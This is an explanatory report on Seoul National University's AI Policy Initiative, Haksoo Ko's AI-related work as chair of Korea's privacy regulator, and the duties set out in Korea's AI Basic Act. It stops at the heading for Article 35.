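# The Seoul National University AI Policy Initiative and Korean AI governance

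## What is the Seoul National University AI Policy Initiative, and what does it do?

The Seoul National University AI Policy Initiative (SAPI) is a law and policy group at the university's law school in South Korea, and has been active since 2017. It holds conferences and smaller colloquia on how governments should deal with AI, and it helped the internet company NAVER write its AI principles. Its director, Yong Lim, publishes research on Korean AI policy. A former co-director, Haksoo Ko, chaired South Korea's data protection regulator from 2022 to 2025.

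Several public bodies share AI policy in Korea. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the Science Ministry) has led much of the national planning. It also administers the AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law, which passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. The ministry prepared the decree that fills in the Act's details. The Personal Information Protection Commission (the Privacy Commission) enforces data protection law, including against companies that build AI. The National Assembly passes the statutes, but many bills start in a ministry because the constitution lets the government propose them (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024, *A Tough Balancing Act*). The AI Basic Act instead began as 19 bills introduced by legislators, which an Assembly committee merged.

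Ministries also consult professors through task forces and advisory committees. For instance, after the government announced a national AI strategy in 2019, an expert group compared existing ethics principles from Korea and abroad, published a draft and spent a year collecting comments before the ministries adopted a final text. A law professor can therefore advise a ministry as an individual, without their research group taking part. This distinction matters for SAPI because its best-known members have held public posts. Others at the law school, such as Sangchul Park, write on AI law but have no documented membership in SAPI.

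### People and organisation

SAPI is part of the law school's Center for Law and Economics. The OECD's profile page *Haksoo Ko* lists Ko as SAPI's "Co-director". The page is undated, but it also lists Ko as president of the Korean Association for AI and Law, a separate scholarly society that Ko led from 2020 to 2022, so it describes the years just before Ko became a regulator. Ko holds a law degree and a doctorate in economics from Columbia University, practised law in New York and Seoul, and teaches data privacy and AI law. The profile also mentions regular service on Korean government advisory committees, which Ko did personally and not for SAPI.

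Lim is an associate professor who specialises in competition and governance in digital markets. OECD's *Yong Lim* describes Lim as SAPI's "co-founder and director", which implies at least one other founder, but the profile names none. Lim still headed the group in June 2026. Ko had returned to the university by then and co-hosted SAPI's conference that month, but it is unclear whether Ko has also returned as co-director.

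There is little public information about SAPI's size or funding. The directors' profiles and the conference notices do not give its budget, funders or staff count. The one grant on record supported an article by Park, Cho and Lim, not the group itself. The grant came from the National Research Foundation of Korea, with funding from the Science Ministry, whose policies the article examines.

SAPI's closest partner is the university's Center for Trustworthy AI (CTAI), a separate body with a broader scope. CTAI's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* describes the center as a "Convergence Research Center" that combines engineering, the humanities and the social sciences. Its three research groups work on fairness and safety, on transparency and explainability, and on robustness, security and privacy. It produces patents and open-source software as well as papers. The two bodies run events together,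 and CTAI lists SAPI's colloquia among its own conferences, so it is sometimes hard to tell which of them held an event. An entry in CTAI's calendar or press list is therefore weak evidence of SAPI's involvement unless it names SAPI.

A third body has a confusingly similar name. 강 (2026), in *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다*, reported that the Science Ministry and the National Information Society Agency, a public agency, opened an "AI Policy Center" in Seoul on 30 June 2026 to support national AI policy, help revise laws and study the effects of AI's spread. The center belongs to the government and has no documented link to SAPI.

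### Work with NAVER

Apart from its conferences, SAPI's best-documented work as an organization is with NAVER, which runs Korea's most popular portal and search engine. NAVER published its AI Ethics Principles in collaboration with SAPI in February 2021. Later that year, the company issued a report with SAPI on the principles and the difficulties it had in writing them. A second report, in December 2022, covered cases in which NAVER had applied the principles to its products.

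This was self-regulation, which the Korean government was encouraging at the time, with a university group as the company's partner. The description is a participant's account, since it comes from Park and two colleagues, one of whom is Lim, the director of SAPI. The article records what the partners published but does not discuss whether NAVER would have built anything differently without the principles.

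### Conferences

Most of SAPI's visible activity is hosting meetings. Robbins, who spoke at the 2026 conference, writes in *AI and the DMZ* that Lim and SAPI have hosted such meetings since 2017. There are few records of the early ones. One was probably a one-day event on whether people can trust AI, held on a 23 August at the Korea Press Center in Seoul. *AI Policy for the Future*, a notice from APRU, an association of Pacific Rim universities, lists the event's themes as accountability, fairness and equity. The notice gives no year and names the host only as the "Seoul National University Initiative".

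More is documented for 2024. CTAI lists a Seoul AI Policy Conference on 12 and 13 August, and Korean newspapers ran several stories over the same days, mostly about Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. According to the headlines that CTAI collected, Kwon said that safety has to improve as AI becomes more capable, but also that AI is at a very early stage and people should stay optimistic. Another story called for more flexible privacy law. On 14 August the technology site ZDNet Korea reported Lim's view that Korea should lead global AI governance.

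SAPI then turned to competition law, holding an international symposium on 23 September 2024 on how major countries regulate digital platforms. Seoul National University's *SNU NOW / Events* announced it as a joint event with the Center for Technology, Innovation and Competition at the University of Pennsylvania. The partnership continued in 2026, when Christopher Yoo, the centre's founding director, co-hosted SAPI's conference.

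The Seoul AI Policy Conference took place on 21 August 2025, eight months after the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act and five months before the Act took effect. Two SAPI colloquia in July had helped prepare for the conference. The first, on 1 July, drew lessons from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones. The second, on 24 July, dealt with generative AI, free speech and democracy.

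CTAI's *SEOUL AI POLICY CONFERENCE 2025* (2025) presents the August meeting as a continuation of SAPI's work since 2017, with experts "from academia and practice, both in Korea and abroad". SAPI organised it with CTAI on the theme of coexistence in the age of AI. The *Law Times*, a Korean legal newspaper, described the aim as finding answers to the social conflicts that AI causes. A second *Law Times* story of the same date was about whether AI in the courtroom is an opportunity or a risk. This was a practical question for Korean judges, since the judiciary had set up a committee in April 2025 to discuss the use of AI in trials. CTAI lists seven press items on or around the conference, several of them announcements. Their headlines give topics but no speakers or conclusions, so they show what SAPI thought worth discussing that summer but little about how the discussions turned out.

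In 2026 SAPI held at least one more colloquium with an outside speaker, Erin Egan of Meta, on how Korea could become one of the world's top three AI powers. CTAI lists it as the second of the year. The large conference followed on 16 and 17 June at the Plaza Hotel in Seoul, titled "Frontier Issues in AI Governance: Agents at the Gate". Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Lim organised the conference with Eun-Ju Lee, a professor of communication at the university, and Yoo and Ko co-hosted. Robbins counted 15 sessions and heard from others that it was the biggest edition so far.

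Dependence on foreign technology was a recurring topic over the two days. A few days earlier, participants had lost access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, and Robbins recalls that everyone was thinking about sovereignty. Lim interviewed Gregory Allen about semiconductor strategy and what national sovereignty means in AI. According to press headlines that CTAI collected, Allen advised Korea to make itself indispensable to the global supply chain and stop pursuing self-sufficiency. Allen also thought that Washington cannot block China's rise in AI and should try to slow it.

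The competition session was about whether competition authorities should act faster when technology outpaces the law. John Newman said they should, because delay is harmful. CTAI lists two newspaper stories under this session. One calls for competition policy to catch up before agents arrive. The other has a headline that the AI Basic Act should focus on promotion, not regulation. The headline doesn't attribute this view to anyone, so it can't be taken as SAPI's position.

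Several sessions dealt with how much a person should control an agent. Lawyers on the legal technology panel favoured a "human-in-command" design, in which an agent never sends an email to a client, an opponent or a court. Trevor Quick reported that nearly 69 percent of legal professionals now use generative AI, up from 31 percent in 2025. Ko moderated the panel on security and privacy, where Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University warned that the human who supervises an agent can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that the system caused. On the health panel, Paige Nong said that patients want to know when AI is used in their treatment and that hospitals generally do not tell them.

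Other speakers compared the Korean Act with the European one, and Tran Kien discussed whether Vietnam's 2025 AI law is better suited to reducing risk or promoting growth. Robbins was an invited speaker who clearly enjoyed the event and admits taking no notes at some sessions. The account is good evidence of who came and what they discussed, but it gives no example of a ministry or legislator doing anything differently because of the meeting.

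### Research by SAPI's members

Lim's field is competition. The OECD profile lists work on digital platforms, data ownership, users' ability to move their data to another service, and privacy. According to the profile, Lim has also contributed to government policy on digital competition and helped companies set up safeguards for AI and extended reality. In June 2024 Lim spoke on AI and competition at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that issued one of the first international sets of AI principles.

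*A Tough Balancing Act* is the fullest statement of how someone inside SAPI sees Korean AI policy. It appeared in July 2024, five months before the AI Basic Act passed. Lim wrote it with Do Hyun Park of the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology and Eunjung Cho of ETH Zurich. It is a history, and its two main claims are that Korea put the growth of AI ahead of preventing harm, at least at first, and that the government had an outsized role in shaping the debate, even where it asked companies to regulate themselves.

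In December 2016, a group of ministries led by the Science Ministry published a master plan for an "intelligent information society". Its main tasks included an ethical and legal framework, and a presidential committee took over the plan in 2017. In 2018, the Science Ministry and two partners issued the PACT principles (publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency), which assigned responsibilities to developers, providers and users. Park and colleagues call these Korea's first official ethics principles related to AI. They add that trust in AI still got little attention in these years because policymakers worried more that early regulation would stifle innovation.

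The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence of December 2019 was the first government initiative to directly address AI's effects on society. It called for standards of trustworthy AI in line with global norms but did not specify their content. The ministries did so on 23 December 2020, when they jointly adopted the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Ethical Standards, which contain three principles and ten requirements and are not legally binding. Most of the content resembled guidance from other countries, but the standards stood out for their stated aim of a "self-regulatory environment" that would avoid constraints on research and industrial growth. Park and colleagues think that making industry growth one of the main goals of an ethics document shows a "promote-first, regulate-later" approach, which they see as an undercurrent of Korean policy ever since.

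#### AlphaGo and Iruda

Public opinion is part of the explanation, along with official documents, and two events moved it in opposite directions. One came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at go, a board game with a large following in Korea. The match shocked and fascinated the public, and its overall effect on attitudes to AI was positive. Park and colleagues contrast this with a charter of robot ethics that the government drafted in 2007 but never adopted. Most robots in Korea worked in factories, where few people met them, and the charter never attracted much interest.

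The second event involved Iruda, or Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. The company ScatterLab launched it in December 2020, and it drew hundreds of thousands of users in under a month. A language model trained on real conversations chose the chatbot's replies by picking whole sentences from a database of messages by women in their twenties. Users soon found that the chatbot made discriminatory remarks and disclosed personal data. ScatterLab suspended the service and later scrapped the model.

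The Privacy Commission opened an investigation in January 2021 and imposed fines and corrective measures in April. It found that ScatterLab had taken messages from users of its other services without proper consent. Since 2020, Korean law had let companies process pseudonymised data, in which identifying details are replaced with codes or something similar, for scientific research without consent. The Commission rejected ScatterLab's defence that this exception applied, because the company had not done enough to pseudonymise the messages and because sending people's sentences out again through a chatbot was not scientific research. In October 2022 ScatterLab launched a second version that generates its own sentences. Park and colleagues think this version is more likely to qualify for the exception.

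They call this the first time Korean authorities treated a failure of AI governance as a breach of existing law. It also led to a change in the AI bills introduced in the Assembly. The six AI-related bills they list from the session that ended in May 2020 mostly promoted the technology, and all six lapsed. After Iruda, the bills differed in how strictly they regulated AI. Nearly three-quarters of the text of a July 2021 bill dealt with developing and using AI. The bill required developers only to "endeavor" to make AI trustworthy, and it set no sanctions for breaches of its governance rules. A November 2021 bill put specific duties on developers and businesses and defined seven kinds of high-risk AI, including systems for hiring, loan ratings and criminal investigation.

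Later bills mixed the two approaches. A 2022 bill kept the high-risk category but also stated a principle of "preferential permission and ex-post regulation", which means allowing first and dealing with harm afterwards. Its drafters took the wording from a general 2018 law on administrative regulation, which is good evidence for the article's point that older technology policy steered the AI debate. A consolidated bill in 2023 kept the principle. Industry objected to its high-risk duties, civil society groups thought it was too permissive, and it stalled.

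#### How well the explanation holds up

Park and colleagues conclude that events that caught the public's imagination, rather than changes of government, drove Korean policy. Foreign commitments added little pressure, since the OECD and UNESCO principles that Korea helped write were voluntary.

The dates support only part of this. The ministries adopted their ethical standards in the same month that Iruda launched, after a year of consultation, so the scandal cannot explain why they wanted standards. It could better explain the stricter bills of 2021. But the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April of that year, and the November bill resembles it, as the article notes. The European proposal may have mattered as much as the scandal, and a chronological account cannot separate their effects.

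The claim that the government influenced companies has a similar weakness. Park and colleagues infer this influence partly from the resemblance between company guidelines and official guidance. But they also say the official standards followed principles already in use around the world, which companies could have copied directly. Kakao, which runs the country's leading messaging app, published its algorithm ethics charter in January 2018, almost three years before the ministries adopted their standards.

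The article is cautious about what should come next. It reports both the case for a precautionary law on the European model and the objection that fixed lists of prohibited or high-risk AI can regulate too much or too little when there is not enough evidence behind them. For the objection, it cites Sangchul Park, among others, and its acknowledgments thank Park and Ko for comments. It predicted that the National Assembly would weigh the merits and drawbacks of each proposal rather than simply adopt another jurisdiction's framework. The consolidated bill had already lapsed when the article appeared in July 2024, because the Assembly's term had ended on 29 May.

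## What did Haksoo Ko do about AI as head of the privacy regulator?

Haksoo Ko became chair of the Privacy Commission in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ko, a lawyer and economist, had taught at the university's law school since 2007. The Commission's own career record also lists several posts advising government on data, the latest as chair of a legal task force under the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. (English-language sources also spell the name Ko Hak-soo, Koh Haksoo and Goh Hak-su.)

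The chair has ministerial rank but sits with eight other commissioners. The decisions described here are therefore the Commission's, while the speeches and a later essay are Ko's. SAPI, which Ko had co-directed, has no documented role in any of them.

### Why a privacy regulator deals with AI

Language models are trained on large amounts of text, some of it about identifiable people. A model can also repeat personal details in its answers, which was one of the problems with the chatbot Iruda. The Personal Information Protection Act applies in both situations, so the Commission could act against AI companies years before Korea had a general AI law.

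Article 37-2 of the Act, in force since 15 March 2024, also gives people rights over decisions that a fully automated system makes about them by processing personal data, such as rejecting a job applicant. They can ask for an explanation or a review, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *「개인정보 보호법 시행령」 개정안 국무회의 의결* (2024). They can also refuse a decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. According to a later note by Shin & Kim, an explanation must cover the result, the main types of personal data used and how those data affected the outcome.

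People lose the right to refuse a decision if the organisation made clear in advance, for example in a contract or consent form, that it would be automated. They can then only ask for an explanation or a review. The organisation can also reject a request if it has a good reason, such as a risk to someone else's life or property. The article covers only fully automated decisions, so it doesn't help a job applicant if the employer reads an AI score and then uses its own judgement to decide.

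### Principles and guidance

Ko thought detailed rules would not work for AI. At an American Chamber of Commerce event in July 2024, Ko said the Act dated from the "analog era" and that regulators had "no choice" but to move from rules to principles because the technology changes so much (Cho, *Amcham hosts discussion on privacy policies in AI era*).

Self-driving cars illustrate the difference between a rule and a principle. A rule might require developers to blur every face in their training video, while a principle would require them to protect people in proportion to the risk and would allow other safeguards. The Commission let some developers use unblurred footage in time-limited trials, under conditions such as strict control over who could see it.

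Ko acknowledges that companies may not know what a principle requires of them, so the Commission published a series of guidelines. The first, in February 2024, covered pseudonymising unstructured data such as images and free text. Guidance on training AI with publicly available personal data followed in July, and a model for managing AI privacy risks in December. A guide to generative AI came out on 6 August 2025.

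Under the 2025 guide, anyone training a large model can use personal details from public web pages without consent by relying on "legitimate interests", a ground in the Act that applies when the organisation's interest clearly outweighs the person's rights. The law firm Baker McKenzie says developers who rely on this ground should check where their data comes from, filter what the model produces and give people a workable way to exercise their rights. They should also remove resident registration numbers and bank account numbers before training. For data that is not public, developers need consent, a purpose reasonably related to the original one, or pseudonymisation.

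The guidelines are not legally binding, but Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises companies to treat them as mandatory because the Commission's orders "routinely reward" companies that can document compliance. If Min is right, the guidelines work much like detailed rules, except that the Commission can revise them without going to the National Assembly.

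### Agreeing a design before launch

A company that is still unsure whether an unusual product is legal can ask the Commission before launch through its "prior adequacy review". The Commission announced a pilot on 11 October 2023 and adopted operating rules on 27 March 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted PIPC operating regulations for Prior Appropriateness Review System*. The procedure became official that April.

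Companies apply voluntarily, describing how they plan to process personal data and what safeguards they will use. The Commission assesses the plan against the risks, and the two sides work out any changes. If the Commission is satisfied, it confirms that the design fits its interpretation of the law, and the company accepts later audits in return. Ko calls this "ex ante comfort", which seems to be less than immunity. The confirmation applies to the design the company proposed, so a company that built something else could not rely on it.

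Meta used the procedure for a facial recognition tool to find scam adverts, in which fraudsters used photographs of celebrities to promote fake investments. It could ask the celebrities for consent, but not everyone else whose face might appear in a suspicious advert. The Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Celebrity Impersonation Ads"... Meta Discusses New Technology Implementation* describes the solution the commissioners approved on 28 May 2025. Meta stores facial measurements only for celebrities who sign up, and deletes them if the celebrity withdraws. It measures a face in a suspicious advert once, compares it with the stored measurements and immediately deletes the result. Meta also agreed to use the measurements only for this purpose and to give the Commission server logs as evidence.

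Meta had already been fined 6.46 billion won in 2021 for using similar technology to create and store facial templates of 200,000 Korean users without proper consent, according to Biometric Update's *Meta cleared to fight 'celeb-bait' ads with facial recognition in South Korea*. The 2025 design avoided that problem by asking for consent where Meta could get it and keeping almost no data otherwise.

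In an exit interview with The Asia Business Daily, *Goh Haksoo, Chairperson of the Personal Information Protection Commission*, Ko said that by the end of September 2025 the Commission had worked out compliance measures in 15 cases, and seven of the services had launched or were in testing. One of the seven was Face Pay, a facial-recognition payment service from the company Toss, which 200,000 franchise stores were using by then. The figures show that companies wanted the procedure, but they are not evidence that it protected people, since Ko did not say how many plans the Commission rejected or what its later checks found.

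### Enforcement

In September 2022, just before Ko's appointment, the Commission imposed record fines on Google and Meta for tracking users. Its first fine on OpenAI, in late July 2023, was far smaller, at 3.6 million won (less than US$3,000). That March, ChatGPT had leaked names, email addresses, card details and other data of 687 paying Korean users, and OpenAI had not reported the leak within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Personal Information Protection Commission ruling in an investigation into OpenAI compliance*. The fine was only for the late report. The Korea Times reported that the Commission did not hold OpenAI responsible for lax protection, though it recommended steps to prevent another leak. The Commission also announced another fine on Meta, of 7.4 billion won, for using personal data in targeted advertising without consent.

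From autumn 2023, the Commission had a new power to inspect a service before any harm had come to light. It used this power on six major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The inspection took about five months and ended in 2024 with what Ko describes as several minor corrective recommendations.

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek launched in Korea on 15 January 2025. The Commission sent the company questions on 31 January and soon found that user data was going to other companies. It recommended a temporary suspension, and DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean app stores on 15 February, though people who already had the app could keep using it. In its press release, quoted by Fortune (2025), the Commission said that bringing the app into line with Korean law would "inevitably take a significant amount of time".

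The Commission published its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent data to several companies in China and the United States without proper consent. It sent the text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance. DeepSeek said that it needed the transfers for security and to improve its service. The Commission replied that this did not require sending whole prompts, and DeepSeek had stopped doing so on 10 April, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reported. The company had also trained its models on prompts without letting users opt out, and had no age check to enforce its ban on children under 14.

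The Commission issued DeepSeek a corrective recommendation and no fine, according to the official statement summarised in MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025). It asked DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had transferred, establish a legal basis for any future transfers and publish a privacy policy in Korean. Such a recommendation is not binding at first, but if the company accepts it within ten days, it has the force of a correction order and the company must report its progress within 60 days. The milder treatment is also reflected in the Commission's list of press releases, where it announces "status examination results" for DeepSeek but writes that it "sanctions" the shopping platform Temu.

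Downloads resumed on 28 April. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* described DeepSeek's response at the time as partial acceptance, while *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a legal study of regulators' responses worldwide, says that the company accepted the recommendations and that they became binding. The study contrasts this with Italy, where the regulator banned the service within days and the ban was still in force a year later. It credits the Korean result partly to the Commission's reputation for tough enforcement. But DeepSeek had told the Italian regulator that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, so it may have cared more about the Korean market.

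The Commission was much tougher in January 2025 with Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service. Kakao Pay had sent data on 40 million users to Alipay, a Chinese payment company, which used it to build a model that scored customers for Apple. The users had received no notice and given no consent. As Min recounts, the Commission imposed fines of 8.3 billion won and ordered Alipay to delete the model. Having to delete the model is a heavier penalty than having to delete only the data, because a company that keeps the model can go on profiting from the data used to build it.

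### Privacy as a problem of mechanism design

After leaving office, Ko defended this record in *Innovation and Data Privacy Are Not Natural Enemies*, an essay for the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. Ko writes that people repeatedly asked them as chair whether they were a real defender of privacy or a supporter of unrestricted data use, which Ko considers a false choice. Ko thinks companies are usually held back by uncertainty about whether there is a legal way to do something new, not by privacy protection.

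In economics, "mechanism design" means setting up rules so that people with different information and goals still reach a good result. In the prior adequacy review, the company knows how its system works, and the Commission knows how it will interpret the law. A company that fears punishment will keep quiet about its system, so the Commission has to convince companies that it will not use what they disclose against them. It also needs enough technical expertise to judge what they say. The company gets predictability, the public gets safeguards that the Commission can check, and the Commission learns how new systems work.

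This describes the Meta case well, where a technical change removed most of the conflict. It fits less well when the conflict remains, as when a developer trains on unblurred street video. However carefully the developer guards the footage, passers-by are exposed to some risk, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Ko writes that zero risk is unrealistic, which amounts to accepting that some trade-off remains.

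Another objection is that all this favours industry. Ko's essay mentions it only in passing, saying that privacy advocates may see "de facto deregulation" when regulators demand safeguards but do not put them into practice. A critic could add that in the review, as Ko describes it, the company negotiates with the Commission and the people whose data is at stake take no part. In a November 2023 interview with Jie, Ko said of Korea's AI guidelines, "We're willing to reflect industry-wide voices more than the EU" (Jie, *South Korea strives to set global standards for data protection*). The 2025 guide then gave developers a way to train on public personal data without consent.

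The enforcement record is evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that the Commission just wanted to please industry. The Commission ordered Alipay to delete a model, and in November 2024 it fined Meta 21.6 billion won for processing sensitive data, such as users' political views, without separate consent. But these cases were about data transfers and advertising. When the Commission looked at how the large American and Korean developers trained their language models, it asked for minor corrections. The developers may have been mostly complying, or the Commission's standard may have been lenient. Ko's essay doesn't give enough detail about the inspection to tell which.

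### The UN, and the Commission after Ko

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed Ko to a new advisory body on AI as one of 39 members chosen from about 2,000 candidates. The body's task was to recommend how countries should govern AI together and whether they needed a new international organisation. Ko hoped to mediate between the countries that lead in the technology and those that mainly use it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *UN Appoints Go Hak-su, Chair of the Personal Information Protection Commission*.

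Ko's three-year term ended in October 2025, and Ko went back to teaching at the university. In the exit interview, Ko called for a "Prevention Bureau" within the Commission because several departments were sharing the work of advising companies before launch.

Ko's successor, Song Kyung-hee, took office on 10 October 2025 and promised to strengthen data protection and support Korea's aim of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers, as Lee reported in *South Korea's privacy watchdog inaugurates new chair with eye on AI ambitions* (2025). Much of Ko's approach has continued. In November 2025 the Commission introduced the no-action letter, a simpler procedure prepared partly under Ko. Under this procedure, the Commission promises not to take enforcement action if specified facts and conditions hold. A council of officials and outside experts on AI and privacy, set up in October 2023,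 still meets.

Song's Commission has also gone further in opening up data. An amendment to the Act, in force from 9 March 2027, will let developers use personal data in its original form to build AI for public or social purposes, under extra safeguards. A draft decree that the Commission published on 23 November 2026 would require developers to put someone in charge of the data and destroy it once they no longer need it, 박진영 (2026) reported in the *Segye Ilbo* newspaper. Ko's Commission had allowed this use of data case by case, through temporary trials. The amendment makes it a standing legal exception, although the Commission will still deliberate on how the exception is used.

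The bigger visible change is larger fines for data breaches. In 2026 the Commission fined the online retailer Coupang 624.681 billion won, a record according to PIPC's *What's New*, and the telecoms company KT almost 54 billion won. These were not AI cases, and Ko had already been considering higher fines for repeat breaches. By October 2026, organisations had also reported more than twice as many breaches as in all of 2025, so the larger fines don't necessarily mean that Song is stricter than Ko.

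At a press conference on 7 December 2026, Song said the Commission would hire more investigators early in 2027 and publish guidance on AI agents by the end of December. 안세준 (2026) reported for the news site iNews24 that Song said an agent should have access only to the minimum personal data it needs for its task. The guidance will explain how the current Act applies to agents, and Song expects that some of what agents do will need new rules.

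## What does the AI Basic Act require?

The AI Basic Act both promotes and regulates AI. Under Article 1, the Act aims to protect "human rights and dignity" and strengthen "national competitiveness", in the English version published by the American think tank CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). More of its provisions promote AI than regulate it, as Sangchul Park notes in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). Park, a critic of the Act, teaches at the university's law school and has sat on the AI Strategy Committee.

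The Act includes articles on training data, start-ups, small firms, AI clusters and data centres (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). An amendment that the National Assembly passed on 30 December 2025 added more support. Under it, from 21 July 2026, public bodies must consider AI products first when they buy goods or services, and the state can help pay for AI tools for people who have difficulty using them. The ministry's draft decree for these changes, summarised in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), would extend that help to groups such as job seekers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region. The main changes in the draft all concern support and add no duties for companies.

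The president chairs the AI Strategy Committee, which oversees national policy. The original Act called it the National AI Committee, and some English summaries still use that name. The Act also provides for an AI Policy Center, which opened in June 2026, and an AI Safety Institute, which evaluates risks and develops standards. Article 27 covers ethics principles. In August 2026 several ministries issued the Korea AI Ethics Principles, whose preface discusses over-reliance on AI, fair payment for creative work used in training, and disinformation.

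### Who has duties under the Act

The Act's duties apply to AI business operators, meaning developers and suppliers. Developers make AI and provide it to others, while suppliers offer products or services that use a developer's AI. A company can be both. Shin & Kim cite NAVER and OpenAI as developers and Wrtn Technologies, which uses AI models to offer a writing service, as a supplier. Someone who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora and publishes it is only a user, and users have no duties under the Act.

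The official term for suppliers is "AI use business operators". Some English summaries, including one by Shin & Kim, translate this as "deployers", which is misleading because the Science Ministry does not apply the term to companies that only use AI in their own work. Cooley, an American law firm, warns that the Korean categories do not match those of the EU AI Act.

The Act also applies to AI from abroad if it affects users or the market in Korea. There is an exception for national security.

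### Notice and labelling (Article 31)

Article 31 requires operators to tell users in advance if a product or service runs on high-impact AI or generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video). The Enforcement Decree lets them do this in a contract, a manual, the terms of service, an on-screen message or a notice in a shop.

Operators must also label what generative AI produces. According to The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*, the ministry's guideline is more flexible about output that stays inside a service than about output that leaves it. For a chatbot's answer, a logo or a line of text on the screen is enough. A downloadable image needs either a mark that people can recognise or a machine-readable one, such as metadata. An operator that chooses a machine-readable mark must add at least one visible or audible notice, according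 to Park.

The rule is stricter for deepfakes, meaning artificial sound, images or video that people could easily mistake for real. These need a label that users can clearly recognise, so metadata alone is not enough. If the deepfake is part of an artistic work, the operator can present the label in a way that does not spoil the work.

An operator can skip some or all of the notices and labels if a product obviously uses AI, or if the operator uses the AI only for internal business.

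The Act places no duties on users, so it does not require someone who makes a deepfake of a politician and posts it online to label it. The operator of the tool should have marked the video, but the person posting it may be able to crop the mark out.

### Safety duties for the largest systems (Article 32)

Article 32 applies only to systems that meet three conditions in the Enforcement Decree:

- Training the system took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations.
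- The system uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its risks could have a broad and significant effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

To give a sense of scale, 10,000 chips that each did a quadrillion calculations a second would take about 116 days to reach 10^26.

The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The operator must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and report the results of these measures to the Science Minister.

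Few models met the first condition in early 2026, and none of them were Korean. Park cites Epoch AI, a research group whose estimates as of March were 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but calls these estimates speculative. Article 32 would cover these two models only if they also met the other two conditions, which are much harder to measure.

The threshold also counts only the computation used in training. A model can become more capable by using more computation each time it answers a question, so a dangerous system could stay below 10^26.

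Article 32 of the AI Basic Act applies to any AI system that meets the conditions, whereas its closest equivalent in the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

### Checking whether AI is high-impact (Article 33)

Every operator must check before offering an AI product whether it is high-impact. The Act lists ten areas:

- energy supply
- drinking water
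- healthcare systems
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests
- judgements with a significant effect on someone's rights or duties, such as in hiring and lending
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect people, such as who qualifies for a public service
- assessment of pupils from preschool to secondary school

The government can add areas by decree. A system in a listed area qualifies only if it can also significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. Operators that are unsure whether a system qualifies can ask the ministry to decide, and the ministry can consult an expert committee.

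The ministry's guideline of January 2026 narrows the list considerably. As Park summarises it, hiring software counts only if it is fully automated, and a healthcare service only if medical staff cannot actively intervene. A self-driving car counts only if it is Level 4 or higher, meaning it needs no human driver under set conditions. Some loan screening counts even without full automation, if AI significantly affects the result. The ministry said that month that few uses apart from Level 4 cars currently qualify, and that the rules are aimed at future risks.

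The guideline does not bind the courts, which could interpret the Act more broadly. In CSET's translation, the Act's definition covers judgements that significantly affect a person's rights, "such as employment and loan assessments", and does not mention full automation. An employer's software that ranks applicants for a human manager could fit that definition.

### Duties for high-impact AI (Article 34)

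An operator that provides high-impact AI must:

- run a risk management plan
- have a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and what data it learned from, as far as this is technically feasible
- have a plan for protecting users
- put people in charge of overseeing the system
- keep documents that show what it has done

The AI Strategy Committee can add measures. The Enforcement Decree requires operators to keep their records for five years. They must also publish the main points of their plans and the names and contact details of the people overseeing the system, though they can leave out trade secrets.

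In its guideline on operators' duties, which is not legally binding, the ministry says human oversight does not require watching the system around the clock. For lower risks, it can be enough for someone to step in when something goes wrong. Companies can give the job to existing staff who have clear authority to intervene. Users need a way to object to a decision, for example by having a human expert review it.

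The guideline also has advice for companies that use open-source models. These companies may not know how the model works inside, so the ministry suggests testing how it responds to different inputs and tracking weaknesses that other developers report. If a company cannot retrain the model, it can add filters or prepare to switch to a different one.

If the developer has already dealt with risk management, explanation and user protection, the Decree treats the supplier as having done so too, provided the supplier has not significantly changed the system. The supplier can also ask the developer for the information it needs, and the developer must try to cooperate.

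A company that significantly changes the system can become a developer itself. The ministry's example in the guideline is a company that builds a general-purpose model into its own high-impact system. That company is then responsible for the new system, but Park says the guidelines don't settle whether the maker of the original model also has duties.

To reduce overlap with other laws, the Decree also exempts makers of digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with the laws for their own sector. Article 34 therefore has little immediate effect, since Level 4 self-driving cars are the ministry's main example of high-impact AI today.

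### Impact assessment (Article 35)

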